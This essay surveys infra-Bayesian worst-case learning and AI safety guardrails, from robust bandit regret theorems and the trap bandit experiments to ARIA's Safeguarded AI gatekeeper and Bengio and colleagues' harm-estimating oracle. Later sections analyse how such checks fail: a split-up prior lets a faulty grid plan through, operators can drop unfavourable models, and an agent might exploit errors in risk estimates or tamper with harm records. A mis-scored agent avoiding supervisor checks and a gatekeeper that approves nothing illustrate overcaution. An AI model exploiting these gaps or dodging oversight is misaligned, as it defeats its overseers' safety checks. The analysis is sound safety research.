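Having an update rule does not guarantee that an agent will learn anything useful. Most of the results on learning concern robust bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. The agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and an imagined opponent, usually called nature, picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. Nature's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent then sees the outcome and gets a reward.

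Let V* be the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis, that is, the lowest expected reward of the arm for which this is highest. The maximin regret over T rounds is

T × V* − the agent's expected total reward

If regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round approaches zero. For example, regret of √T means an average shortfall of 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Regret can be negative if the environment is more favorable than the worst case the hypothesis allows.

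In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), one road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Every day, an algorithm sets the traffic lights at the two crossings to keep waiting times short. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. How leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and can change without warning. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the two averages but not how the trips divide.

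In the worst case, every driver takes the road with the longer waits, so one of the best settings treats both crossings alike. Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T in this problem, up to logarithmic factors, even if the drivers never settle into a stable pattern.

Appel and Kosoy asked which problems of this kind are learnable, meaning that some algorithm's regret under its worst-case hypothesis grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. The answer depends on what they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. This is roughly how much reward per round an agent might be missing if the truth differs from its current beliefs by only a small distance ε on the actions it is taking. A problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent's total prediction error grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than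 every positive power of ε, the problem is not learnable.

The predictions come from a market like the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds don't fit it. Another bettor profits when the odds imply too much reward. This second bettor is needed because a prediction can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm in fact always pays 0.8 while the market keeps predicting 0.9. A classical learner would not need the second bettor, because accurate predictions can't remain too optimistic. The odds for each action form a single probability distribution, so the agent's forecasts are classical even though its hypotheses are not.

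Appel and Kosoy also apply their theory to robust reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and nature chooses from a credal set at every step. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret after T episodes is at most of order

H√(S³AT)

The best previous regret bound grew with T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the new bound is about 632√T, ignoring the factors it leaves out. The bound on average regret per episode then falls to 0.1 after about 40 million episodes, when the guaranteed reward for an episode is at most 1. Real performance might be much better than this bound, but 40 million episodes is a lot for a world with ten states. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one could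 have regret of order √T.

### Is this paranoia?

Kosoy argues that planning for the worst case need not make an agent paranoid, because the agent assumes the worst only within the limits set by its hypotheses, and it learns which of these limits hold. If it always assumed that a meteor was about to hit it, it would have little reason to do anything useful. But once it has learned a constraint that makes disasters rare, the worst case it plans for must satisfy that constraint.

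A reader of the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa objected that an agent worried about a meteor would spend its time on tearful goodbyes instead of playing a slot machine. Suppose pulling a good arm is worth 60 without a meteor and nothing with one, and saying goodbye is worth 10 either way. An agent that has no probability for the meteor compares the worst cases, 0 for the arm and 10 for the goodbyes, and says goodbye. Appel accepted this, but replied that the agent can give ordinary weights to two hypotheses, such as 95% to "the game goes on as normal" and 5% to "anything could happen". The arm is then worth 0.95 × 60 = 57 and the goodbyes are still worth 10, so the agent plays. It would say goodbye only if the second hypothesis had a weight above 5/6.

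If a disaster would be equally bad whatever the agent did, it would not affect the agent's choice, because a hypothesis that gives every action the same value adds the same amount to each action's total.

Appel and Kosoy's theorems make the reply more precise. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "this arm pays at least 0.5" and "this arm pays at least 0.7". An algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the highest payoff that any true hypothesis guarantees.

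This answers the charge that the agent must always expect a catastrophe, but its caution still depends on the designer, who has to choose the 95% and the 5%. A classical critic can ask why precise weights are acceptable here if they were not within a hypothesis. The agent can also miss opportunities. One arm might always give a reward of 0.9, while the only true hypotheses guarantee 0.7 from a second arm and nothing from the first. An agent that never tries the first arm would then have no regret. The learning results cover repeated rounds or episodes, where a bad choice does no permanent damage.

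### What a computer can do

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle efficiently. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. The balls can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the average outcome to the arm. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order √T, because the problem includes a standard problem for which this limit was already known.

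The algorithm keeps an ellipsoidal region of the combinations of arms and average outcomes that seem possible so far. It plays the arm with the best worst case inside this region. The region starts small, so these worst cases tend to be too optimistic. If the rewards are about as good as expected, regret is low. If the outcomes fall well outside the region, the algorithm enlarges it, which can happen at most a number of times proportional to the logarithm of T. The agent may never learn everything that could happen, but not knowing about outcomes that never occur doesn't add to its regret.

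A first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved this to √T by finding a way to stop early when an arm does badly.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball.
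- The arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. (A simplex of arms is still manageable.)
- The equations multiply three unknown quantities together where the original theory multiplies two.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which such an agent can find the best arm easily, but learning is still hard.

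The first change is the most worrying, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. For example, if a patient has or lacks each of several symptoms, each assignment of probabilities to the possible combinations is a point in a simplex. Hardness results concern the worst cases, so good approximations may exist for many practical problems, but an efficient method for balls may not carry over to simplices.

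### Rivals that change less

Agnostic learning is the usual response when realizability fails. It makes no assumption about the environment and aims to do nearly as well as the best policy on some list. It does not need credal sets, so a designer can use it without giving up classical probability.

With a small number of arms, this is enough. The best arm in hindsight earns at least V* per round on average, so an algorithm that earns nearly as much also has low maximin regret. A standard algorithm, Exp3, does this in polynomial time. In the guessing game, for example, an agent that could guess or decline and kept track of its winnings would soon decline, without any theory of imprecise belief.

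Agnostic learning has weaker guarantees when the list of policies is long. In bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the list's length, and for infinite lists there may be no useful guarantee. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust reinforcement learning problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against V* avoids this because V* is easier to match. In the traffic example, there are infinitely many light settings, and a small change to one might abruptly alter how people drive. A learner can then infer little about one setting's rewards from another's, but the constraint on the total number of trips applies to all of them.

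The easier target also means a weaker guarantee. If the drivers happened to behave in a way that made one setting excellent, a successful agnostic learner would have to do nearly as well as that setting. An infra-Bayesian agent would only have to match what it could have guaranteed against the worst drivers.

Another approach keeps ordinary models and accepts that they are wrong. The bound on regret then includes a term proportional to both T and the distance between the truth and the nearest model. This is reasonable if the nearest model is good everywhere, but Appel and Kosoy note that realistic approximations often hold only within particular regions.

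In most work on robust Markov decision processes, designers start with a simulator and assume that the real world differs from it by at most a fixed margin. The agent trains in the simulator and plans for the worst case within that margin. This is simpler than infra-Bayesianism and suits a robot whose simulator is accurate to within a known error. But the designers have to set the margin in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent tries to learn from experience how far the world can depart from what it expects. Aryal and colleagues add that these models usually treat the environment as independent of the agent's policy, so they don't cover drivers, markets or other programs that respond to predictions of what the agent will do.

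## The trap bandit: what worst-case planning buys and what it costs

Most work on infra-Bayesianism consists of theorems. In 2026, Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that implements the theory for small problems and compared it with classical learners. They first confirmed in four simple games that the program behaves exactly like a Bayesian when its beliefs contain only one distribution. They then looked for cases where the two differ.

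Their most informative test is a game called the trap bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance was 1% and each run lasted 100 pulls. The better arm is therefore worth an average of 0.7 per pull in a safe world and 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 in a risky one, while the worse arm is worth 0.3 in both.

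The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. Once it has a good idea of which arm is better, it compares the worst cases, −9.3 and 0.3, and pulls the worse arm. Its classical rivals start with a precise probability that the world is risky and pull the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret here is the shortfall compared with someone who knows everything about the world:

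| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior on risk 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior on risk 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior on risk 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without being told how common risky worlds were. The Bayesian with the wrong prior did badly because it kept pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe revealed that its world was risky. At a 1% chance per pull, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is about 63%. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this lowered the catastrophe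 rate only to 64.5%.

When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, giving up 0.4 points each time. Avoiding rare catastrophes doesn't make up for this loss. In the 1% of worlds that are risky, the Bayesian can expect to pull the trapped arm about 63 times, losing 9.6 points per pull. Averaged over all worlds, it loses about 6 points per run this way, while the infra-Bayesian agent loses nearly 40 by being cautious.

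### What another prior would have done

A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better, and thinks the world is risky with probability q, expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm, which is less than 0.3 whenever q is above 0.04. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 0.99 and 0.01, one on each side of this threshold. A Bayesian agent with no information about the risk might well have started at 0.5. It would then have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent in both kinds of world, and would also have lost about 40 points in the safe ones.

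This Bayesian would not have learned that a safe world was safe, either. Pulling the worse arm gives no evidence about the trap, and the Bayesian would need more than 300 pulls of the better arm without a catastrophe to lower its credence in risk from 50% to 4%.

A hierarchical prior makes no difference in a single world. If the agent thinks the share of risky worlds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its probability that this world is risky is again 0.5. The prior would make a difference over a series of worlds if the agent were told after each one whether it had been risky. After 24 safe worlds in a row, its estimate for the next would be 1/26, or 3.8%, and it would switch to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent in the experiment would remain cautious, because it has no probability of risk to revise. Its designers could give it ordinary weights for "safe" and "risky", as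 Appel suggested for the agent worried about a meteor, but they would then have to choose the probability that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

Worst-case planning therefore protected the agent when its designers were confidently wrong about the risk. If they had only been unsure, a classical agent could have given them the same protection, with the same drawbacks.

### Two easier tests

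In another game, the chance that each arm gives a reward of 1 can change at every step, and the agent knows only the range. The chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per step than it would have with arm 1, which happens when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 is at 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less than it would have with arm 2.

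The Bayesians in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of these combinations favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2. The average chances would be 0.5 and 0.6, so the choice would be easy.

They also argue that the infra-Bayesian agent is right to stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards, because an opponent might be making arm 1 look attractive now so as to lower its reward later. But an agent can guard against this without ignoring the evidence. Over many rounds, the agnostic learning algorithm Exp3 would average close to 0.4 or better whatever the opponent did, and nearly 0.7 if arm 1 stayed at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4.

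The last test was a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the opaque box yields $10a on average and taking both yields $(11 − 10a), so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice on both sides of this threshold. It also found the best policy in two related games, some versions of which require choosing at random.

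These games matter because learners that estimate the value of each action may never reach the best policy when the environment responds to the policy itself. James Bell and others showed this in 2021, as Aryal and colleagues note. But Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. It only had to calculate the expected reward of each policy, and a classical agent that compared policies this way would make the same choices. The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* have a harder task, because they must learn from their rewards to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these agents do so without using credal sets.

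All of these problems are tiny, with a few possible outcomes and no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues say that extending the program to large or continuous problems remains open. They also acknowledge that its regret is still linear, meaning that the agent can lose a fixed amount per round forever. In a safe trap bandit, it would lose about 400 points over 1,000 pulls.

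This is consistent with the theorems in which regret grows only with √T, because they measure regret only against the reward the agent could have guaranteed. If the hypothesis is "safe or risky", that reward is 0.3 per pull, so an agent that pulls the worse arm forever has no regret by this measure. A designer who looked only at the theoretical regret would see none of the reward that caution gives up in safe worlds.

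### Why a physicalist agent can't object to anything

Worst-case planning has a stranger consequence in infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021 as an extension of the theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explained the motivation with the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. An agent whose hypotheses are about its own observations may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because this is a simple rule about pixels. It is absurd as physics, since nothing is special about that camera. A physicalist agent's hypotheses instead describe the universe from the outside, and the agent locates itself by looking for places where its source code is running.

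The agent's preferences, too, depend only on which programs the universe runs and what they output, and the agent treats a person's experiences as one such program. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The number of copies of a program doesn't matter to the agent. Kosoy argues that this number has no clear meaning, because a computer might do every calculation twice to catch errors, or have thicker wires, and it is hard to say whether either would count as an extra copy.

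The agent can become certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs, perhaps in some structure smaller than anything physicists know about. The agent has no probabilities for these possibilities, so it plans for the worst one. If it dislikes a program, the worst case is that the program is already running somewhere and nothing the agent does can change that, while if it likes a program, the worst case is that the program is running nowhere else.

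Suppose a simulation of a person in agony has value −100 and a small pleasure for someone else has value +1. Someone offers to provide the pleasure if the agent runs the simulation. If the agent declines, its worst case is −100, because the agony may already exist elsewhere. Accepting raises the worst case to −99, so the agent accepts. It always acts as if no event had negative value. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, because running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's standards. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, never running at all is the worst possible outcome, however unpleasant those experiences might be.

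Kosoy told Filan that the principle is "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework", and that they had speculated about it a lot but did not understand it well.

### Does the problem go beyond physicalism?

Critics have argued that an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can reach the same conclusion if it thinks each additional exact copy of a bad experience matters less than the last. Many people share some version of this view, partly because of examples like Kosoy's computer that does everything twice.

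Suppose n exact copies of the agony have a total value of −100√n. An agent would refuse to create one for a benefit of 1 if it assumed that no others existed. But it plans for the worst, and the parts of the universe it has not observed might contain any number of copies. If 10,000 copies already exist, one more lowers the total value by only 100 × (√10,001 − √10,000), or about 0.5, so the agent accepts. The pleasure keeps its full value, because the worst case for good things is that there are none elsewhere.

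One reply is to count every copy in full, so that each additional copy always subtracts 100. This removes the problem for an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent, but physicalism would need major changes because it doesn't count copies at all. Another reply is that a universe has limited resources, so an agent that values good experiences would rarely use any to create suffering. This is somewhat reassuring, but it fails whenever the agent can get something good with few resources by causing suffering.

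The best reply is that the argument needs a hypothesis under which anything could be happening out of sight, and an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can also give some weight to a hypothesis with no hidden copies. In the case most favourable to the critics, there are already enough hidden copies that one more adds no loss. If the hypothesis without hidden copies has weight w, accepting then changes the value of the agent's plan by 1 − 100w, so the agent refuses if w is above 1%. This reply works, but it again depends on a precise weight that no observation could confirm. It isn't available in the original physicalist theory, where every hypothesis allows for hidden programs.

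A classical agent has less of this problem, which comes from assuming that hidden harms exist and hidden benefits don't. It might think there is a 90% chance that the agony already exists elsewhere, in which case one more copy wouldn't matter. But it would have no reason to treat the pleasure differently, so it would value the agony at −10 and the pleasure at +0.1, and would still refuse.

### A repair and its cost

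*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a new version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, with mathematics by Kosoy. The original method for deciding which programs are running keeps every possibility that fits the agent's beliefs about physics, including the possibility that everything is running. The new method starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. A hypothesis can then imply that some program is not running, and the agent can have a reason to keep it from running.

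The new method also has a disadvantage. When an agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics become more specific, the agent can start to accept possibilities about which programs are running that it had ruled out. This should not happen, and in the original theory it never does. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output, or about how it relates to the physical world, concludes that the program is definitely not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running.

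*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has yet proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, so it is unclear whether this oddity would stop them from learning.

### The utility function decides what counts as the worst case

Both the trap bandit and the monotonicity principle show how much worst-case planning depends on the agent's values. In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent avoids the trapped arm only because its designers scored a catastrophe at −1,000. If they had forgotten to penalise catastrophes and scored them at 0, the better arm would be worth 0.7 in every world. With the same beliefs and decision rule, the agent would then pull that arm whenever it could tell which arm was better.

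A smaller error can be enough. With a penalty of L, the worst-case value of the better arm is 0.7 − 0.01L, which is below 0.3 only if L is above 40. If designers scored the catastrophe at −30, the agent would choose that arm despite the risk. Worst-case planning still gives designers much more room to underestimate the harm than a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.01 on the risk, which avoids the arm only if the penalty is above 4,000.

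Worst-case planning leaves designers less room to exaggerate how bad an event is. Suppose the event on the better arm is only a supervisor stopping to check the agent's work, but the designers have mistakenly scored it at −1,000. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.01 would carry on and accept the occasional check. The infra-Bayesian agent would give up more than half its reward to avoid any chance of a check.

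## Safeguarded AI and cautious oracles: safety bounds across many world models

The agent in the trap bandit did its own worst-case planning. Another approach is to prove that an AI system is safe enough before anyone deploys it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, launched a programme on this in 2024. Its first director, David Dalrymple, set out the plan in a thesis. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would need:

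- a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI will affect, which AI systems help to write and human experts audit
- a safety specification, such as a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing
- a proof that the AI meets the specification, which other AI systems search for and a simple, formally verified program checks

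The proof has to establish that

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every initial condition C in a family I

Dalrymple contrasts this with ordinary evaluations, in which testers ask a model a finite list of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. A good result provides little evidence about questions nobody tried, whereas the proof covers every condition in I, tested or not. The proof averages over chance events within each condition, but never across conditions. In credal-set terms, the upper probability of harm must be at most p.

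### Two kinds of uncertainty in one model

Dalrymple wanted a single modelling language for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty because some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities, or even a natural way to spread probability evenly. For example, engineers have years of data on how much electricity people use on winter evenings, but little evidence about which substation an attacker would choose. Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty in separate models would not work, because the models have to fit together. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power grid model. Dalrymple noted that Kosoy and Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism had independently produced almost the same mathematical structure as other research on combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

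Probabilities are hard to combine with sets of possibilities that have no probabilities attached. Theorists describe uncertain processes with monads, which are rules for passing the uncertain result of one step to the next. Each kind of uncertainty has a standard monad, but Varacca and Winskel showed in 2006 that the usual method of joining two monads fails for this pair, as *noDice* (2026) explains. Many researchers use convex sets of distributions instead, but then the order of two unrelated steps can change the answer.

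Suppose one of two pipes is cracked, and nobody has any idea which. A controller tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the first pipe is cracked with probability q, the controller picks the cracked pipe with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. But if the model describes the coin toss first and the crack second, the mathematics of convex sets allows the position of the crack to depend on the toss. The probability of picking the cracked pipe can then be anything from 0 to 1, so an engineer who swapped two lines of the model could lose a valid proof that the risk is at most 50%.

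*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) traced this to an ambiguity. When an unknown appears in two branches of a program, it may be the same unknown both times or two separate ones. Liell-Cock and Staton resolved the ambiguity by giving every unknown a name. If both branches use the same name for the crack, the answer is ½, and if they use different names, it ranges from 0 to 1. They also proved that their method's ranges are never wider than the earlier method's and are sometimes narrower.

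Researchers discussed this solution at an ARIA workshop in March 2024. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) recorded that questions remained about how to implement the names and whether the method would be useful in practice. There is now a working programming language. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) demonstrates it with a robot that has to move forward twice. Each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

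The program finds the exact range by trying every combination of extreme values. There are four combinations for this robot but more than a million for a model with 20 unknowns. A faster method gives bounds that are certain to contain the true range but may be too wide. The program can also search for bad cases step by step, but such a search can't in general prove that no worse case exists.

### A plan that is safe only on average

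Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running a power grid, and the limit on the probability of harm is 1%. There are three models of the grid:

| World model | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 60% | 0.2% |
| Heatwave | 30% | 0.4% |
| Hidden fault in a line | 10% | 5% |

The average is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.74%, so someone who averages over the models will accept the plan. A gatekeeper that requires the limit to hold in all three will reject it because of the fault.

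If the weights are right and the operator cares only about the total harm across many grids, it is reasonable to accept. But people served by a grid with a fault face five times the permitted risk. The average is also sensitive to a weight that engineers may have guessed. If the fault had a weight of 16% and the other two models kept their proportions, the average would exceed 1%.

### A pessimist with a mentor

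An agent can be similarly cautious while starting from an ordinary Bayesian posterior, its set of updated weights. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that lists its world models from most to least probable and stops when the list covers more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed models. In the grid example, the list includes the fault if β is 95%, but stops at the heatwave if β is 85%.

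Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can pass a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It is more likely to do this when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent would in its worst case, and it always does so when that worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it receives always stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

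Their safety theorem protects against disasters that the designers never thought to describe. Take any event that has not happened yet and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The agent's models include a twin of the true model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no evidence can separate the two, so the twin always keeps the same fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the list, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then do something else or ask the mentor. If the true model's prior weight is w, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most

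(1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is 10% and c is 1%, keeping this probability below 5% requires β to be at least 99.995%.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that won't cause an unprecedented disaster may also refuse to try an unprecedented cure until its mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent requires far too much computation to run except with very simple models. They also don't establish how long the agent will take to match the mentor's performance.

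### Harm under a cautious hypothesis

Cohen later worked with Yoshua Bengio and others on a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if it might be too harmful. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares estimating an action's harm to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories. If one member is right but nobody knows which, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct one.

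Their simplest guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm, chooses the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. In the grid example, the products are 0.12%, 0.12% and 0.5%, so it chooses the fault and blocks the plan. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory has a prior above zero, the estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. If the weights shifted to 65%, 33% and 2%, the heatwave would have the largest product, and the guardrail would report 0.4% even if there were a fault and the true probability were 5%.

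An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it does. For this case, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail use the highest estimate of harm from a set of theories. A theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. With a prior of 10% and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.5%. The fault theory easily meets that threshold, so the guardrail blocks the plan.

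They also give a bound that is easier to calculate, because it needs only the largest product of weight and harm. It divides that product by δ times the true theory's prior. In the grid example, this is 0.5% / (5% × 10%) = 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten actions, where the agent learns which actions give high rewards but a reward that is too high causes an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed similarly to a guardrail that averaged over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is weak support for the more complex guardrails, although one small game can't show whether they help in general. Bengio and colleagues also point out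 that risk accumulates over an episode even when the risk of each action is limited. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to compute the posteriors, how to limit overcaution and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate. A later version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) widened the plan to include systems whose probability estimates have only long-run guarantees, provided the systems use adversarial training. This seems to allow guardrails of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose.

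### What imprecision adds

Cohen and Hutter's agent and this guardrail both take the worst case over a set of models. Adding every weighted average of those models would not change the worst case, so in effect they already use a credal set. They calculate this set from a prior and the evidence, whereas experts write down the gatekeeper's family of conditions.

The advantage of calculating the set is that models drop out when the evidence goes against them. If the gatekeeper's family of models were fixed, the model with the hidden fault would keep blocking the plan even after inspectors had checked every line, until someone revised the family.

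But a calculated set depends on how finely the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose they replace the single fault model with 1,000 models, one for each place the fault could be, and give each a weight of 0.01%. The total probability of a fault is still 10%. With α at 0.4%, the guardrail would have included the single fault model, but it now leaves out all 1,000 new ones, so it reports a risk of 0.4% and lets the plan through. The theorem is still correct, but the true theory now has a much smaller prior, so restoring the 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.0005%. A credal set avoids this problem because "there is a fault somewhere" can be one hypothesis that leaves the location open.

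Evidence can't always correct a badly chosen prior. A signal might mean that harm has occurred, or that someone has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio between their weights never changes, and an average over the two would depend on the ratio the designers first chose. Bengio and colleagues note that if α is small enough, the set will probably contain both theories until the recording first fails. The agent could then avoid tampering with the records even once, provided the designers count tampering as harm. This is a good argument for considering the worst case, but it doesn't require giving up the prior.

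Imprecision is most useful when a list of precise models is unlikely to contain the truth, as when modelling attackers or other AI systems. The main guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues depend on the truth being on the list, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism tries to weaken. A gatekeeper's model can leave some behaviour unspecified, but the real world still has to fall within the limits the experts set. Dalrymple therefore planned to monitor systems after deployment for signs that the world had gone outside those limits.

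### Who chooses the models

A family of conditions can be too wide to allow a useful proof. If engineers assume only that each of the robot's moves succeeds with a probability between 0 and 1, they can prove only that its chance of reaching the goal is also between 0 and 1. Narrowing the range makes the result useful but also more likely to be wrong.

Dalrymple's example specification reduces this problem by counting only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. If a model predicts that a storm will black out the whole grid anyway, that model therefore can't block every plan. But the specification also leaves out harm the AI could have prevented. If the rejected plan would have prevented blackouts, the people who suffer from them don't count as harmed, so a gatekeeper can satisfy its specification perfectly by approving nothing.

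Dalrymple expected safety to be expensive. An illustrative calculation in the thesis assumes that safeguarded AI would earn about 17% as much as unconstrained AI for ten years. Although the plan allowed for Knightian uncertainty, comparing strategies required a single probability of an accident with mainstream AI. Dalrymple set it at 50%, arguing that this was the least confident choice.

An operator who wants approval for the grid plan could raise the limit from 1% to 5% or remove the fault from the family of models. Raising the limit is obviously a decision about how much risk to accept. Removing the fault has the same effect but looks like a technical modelling decision. In the Bayesian designs, someone could do the same by changing β, α or the prior.

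A developer who chooses the models has an incentive to leave out unfavourable ones. But if everyone affected can add models, a single person can block any plan by adding a sufficiently pessimistic one. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, treats as unsolved the closely related question of how specifications can reflect acceptable levels of risk in a way that is legitimate for the people they affect. Any process for setting the risk limit should also cover the list of models. Publishing the results for models that the experts considered and left out would also help. Readers could then see that the grid plan has a reported risk of 0.4% only because someone excluded a fault that would raise it to 5%.

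### What became of the programme

ARIA funded research on both the theory of learning and the mathematics of combining uncertainties. Its *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory teams lists a project led by Vanessa Kosoy on topics such as infra-Bayesian regret bounds. ARIA also funded Sam Staton's project at the University of Oxford, dated October 2024 to September 2026 in the university's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*.

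The rest of the programme changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. ARIA therefore cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

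According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total, including £22 million for eight projects on using AI to prove that software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The hope in the original thesis was for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks this is less likely to happen in time and prioritises making society more resilient.

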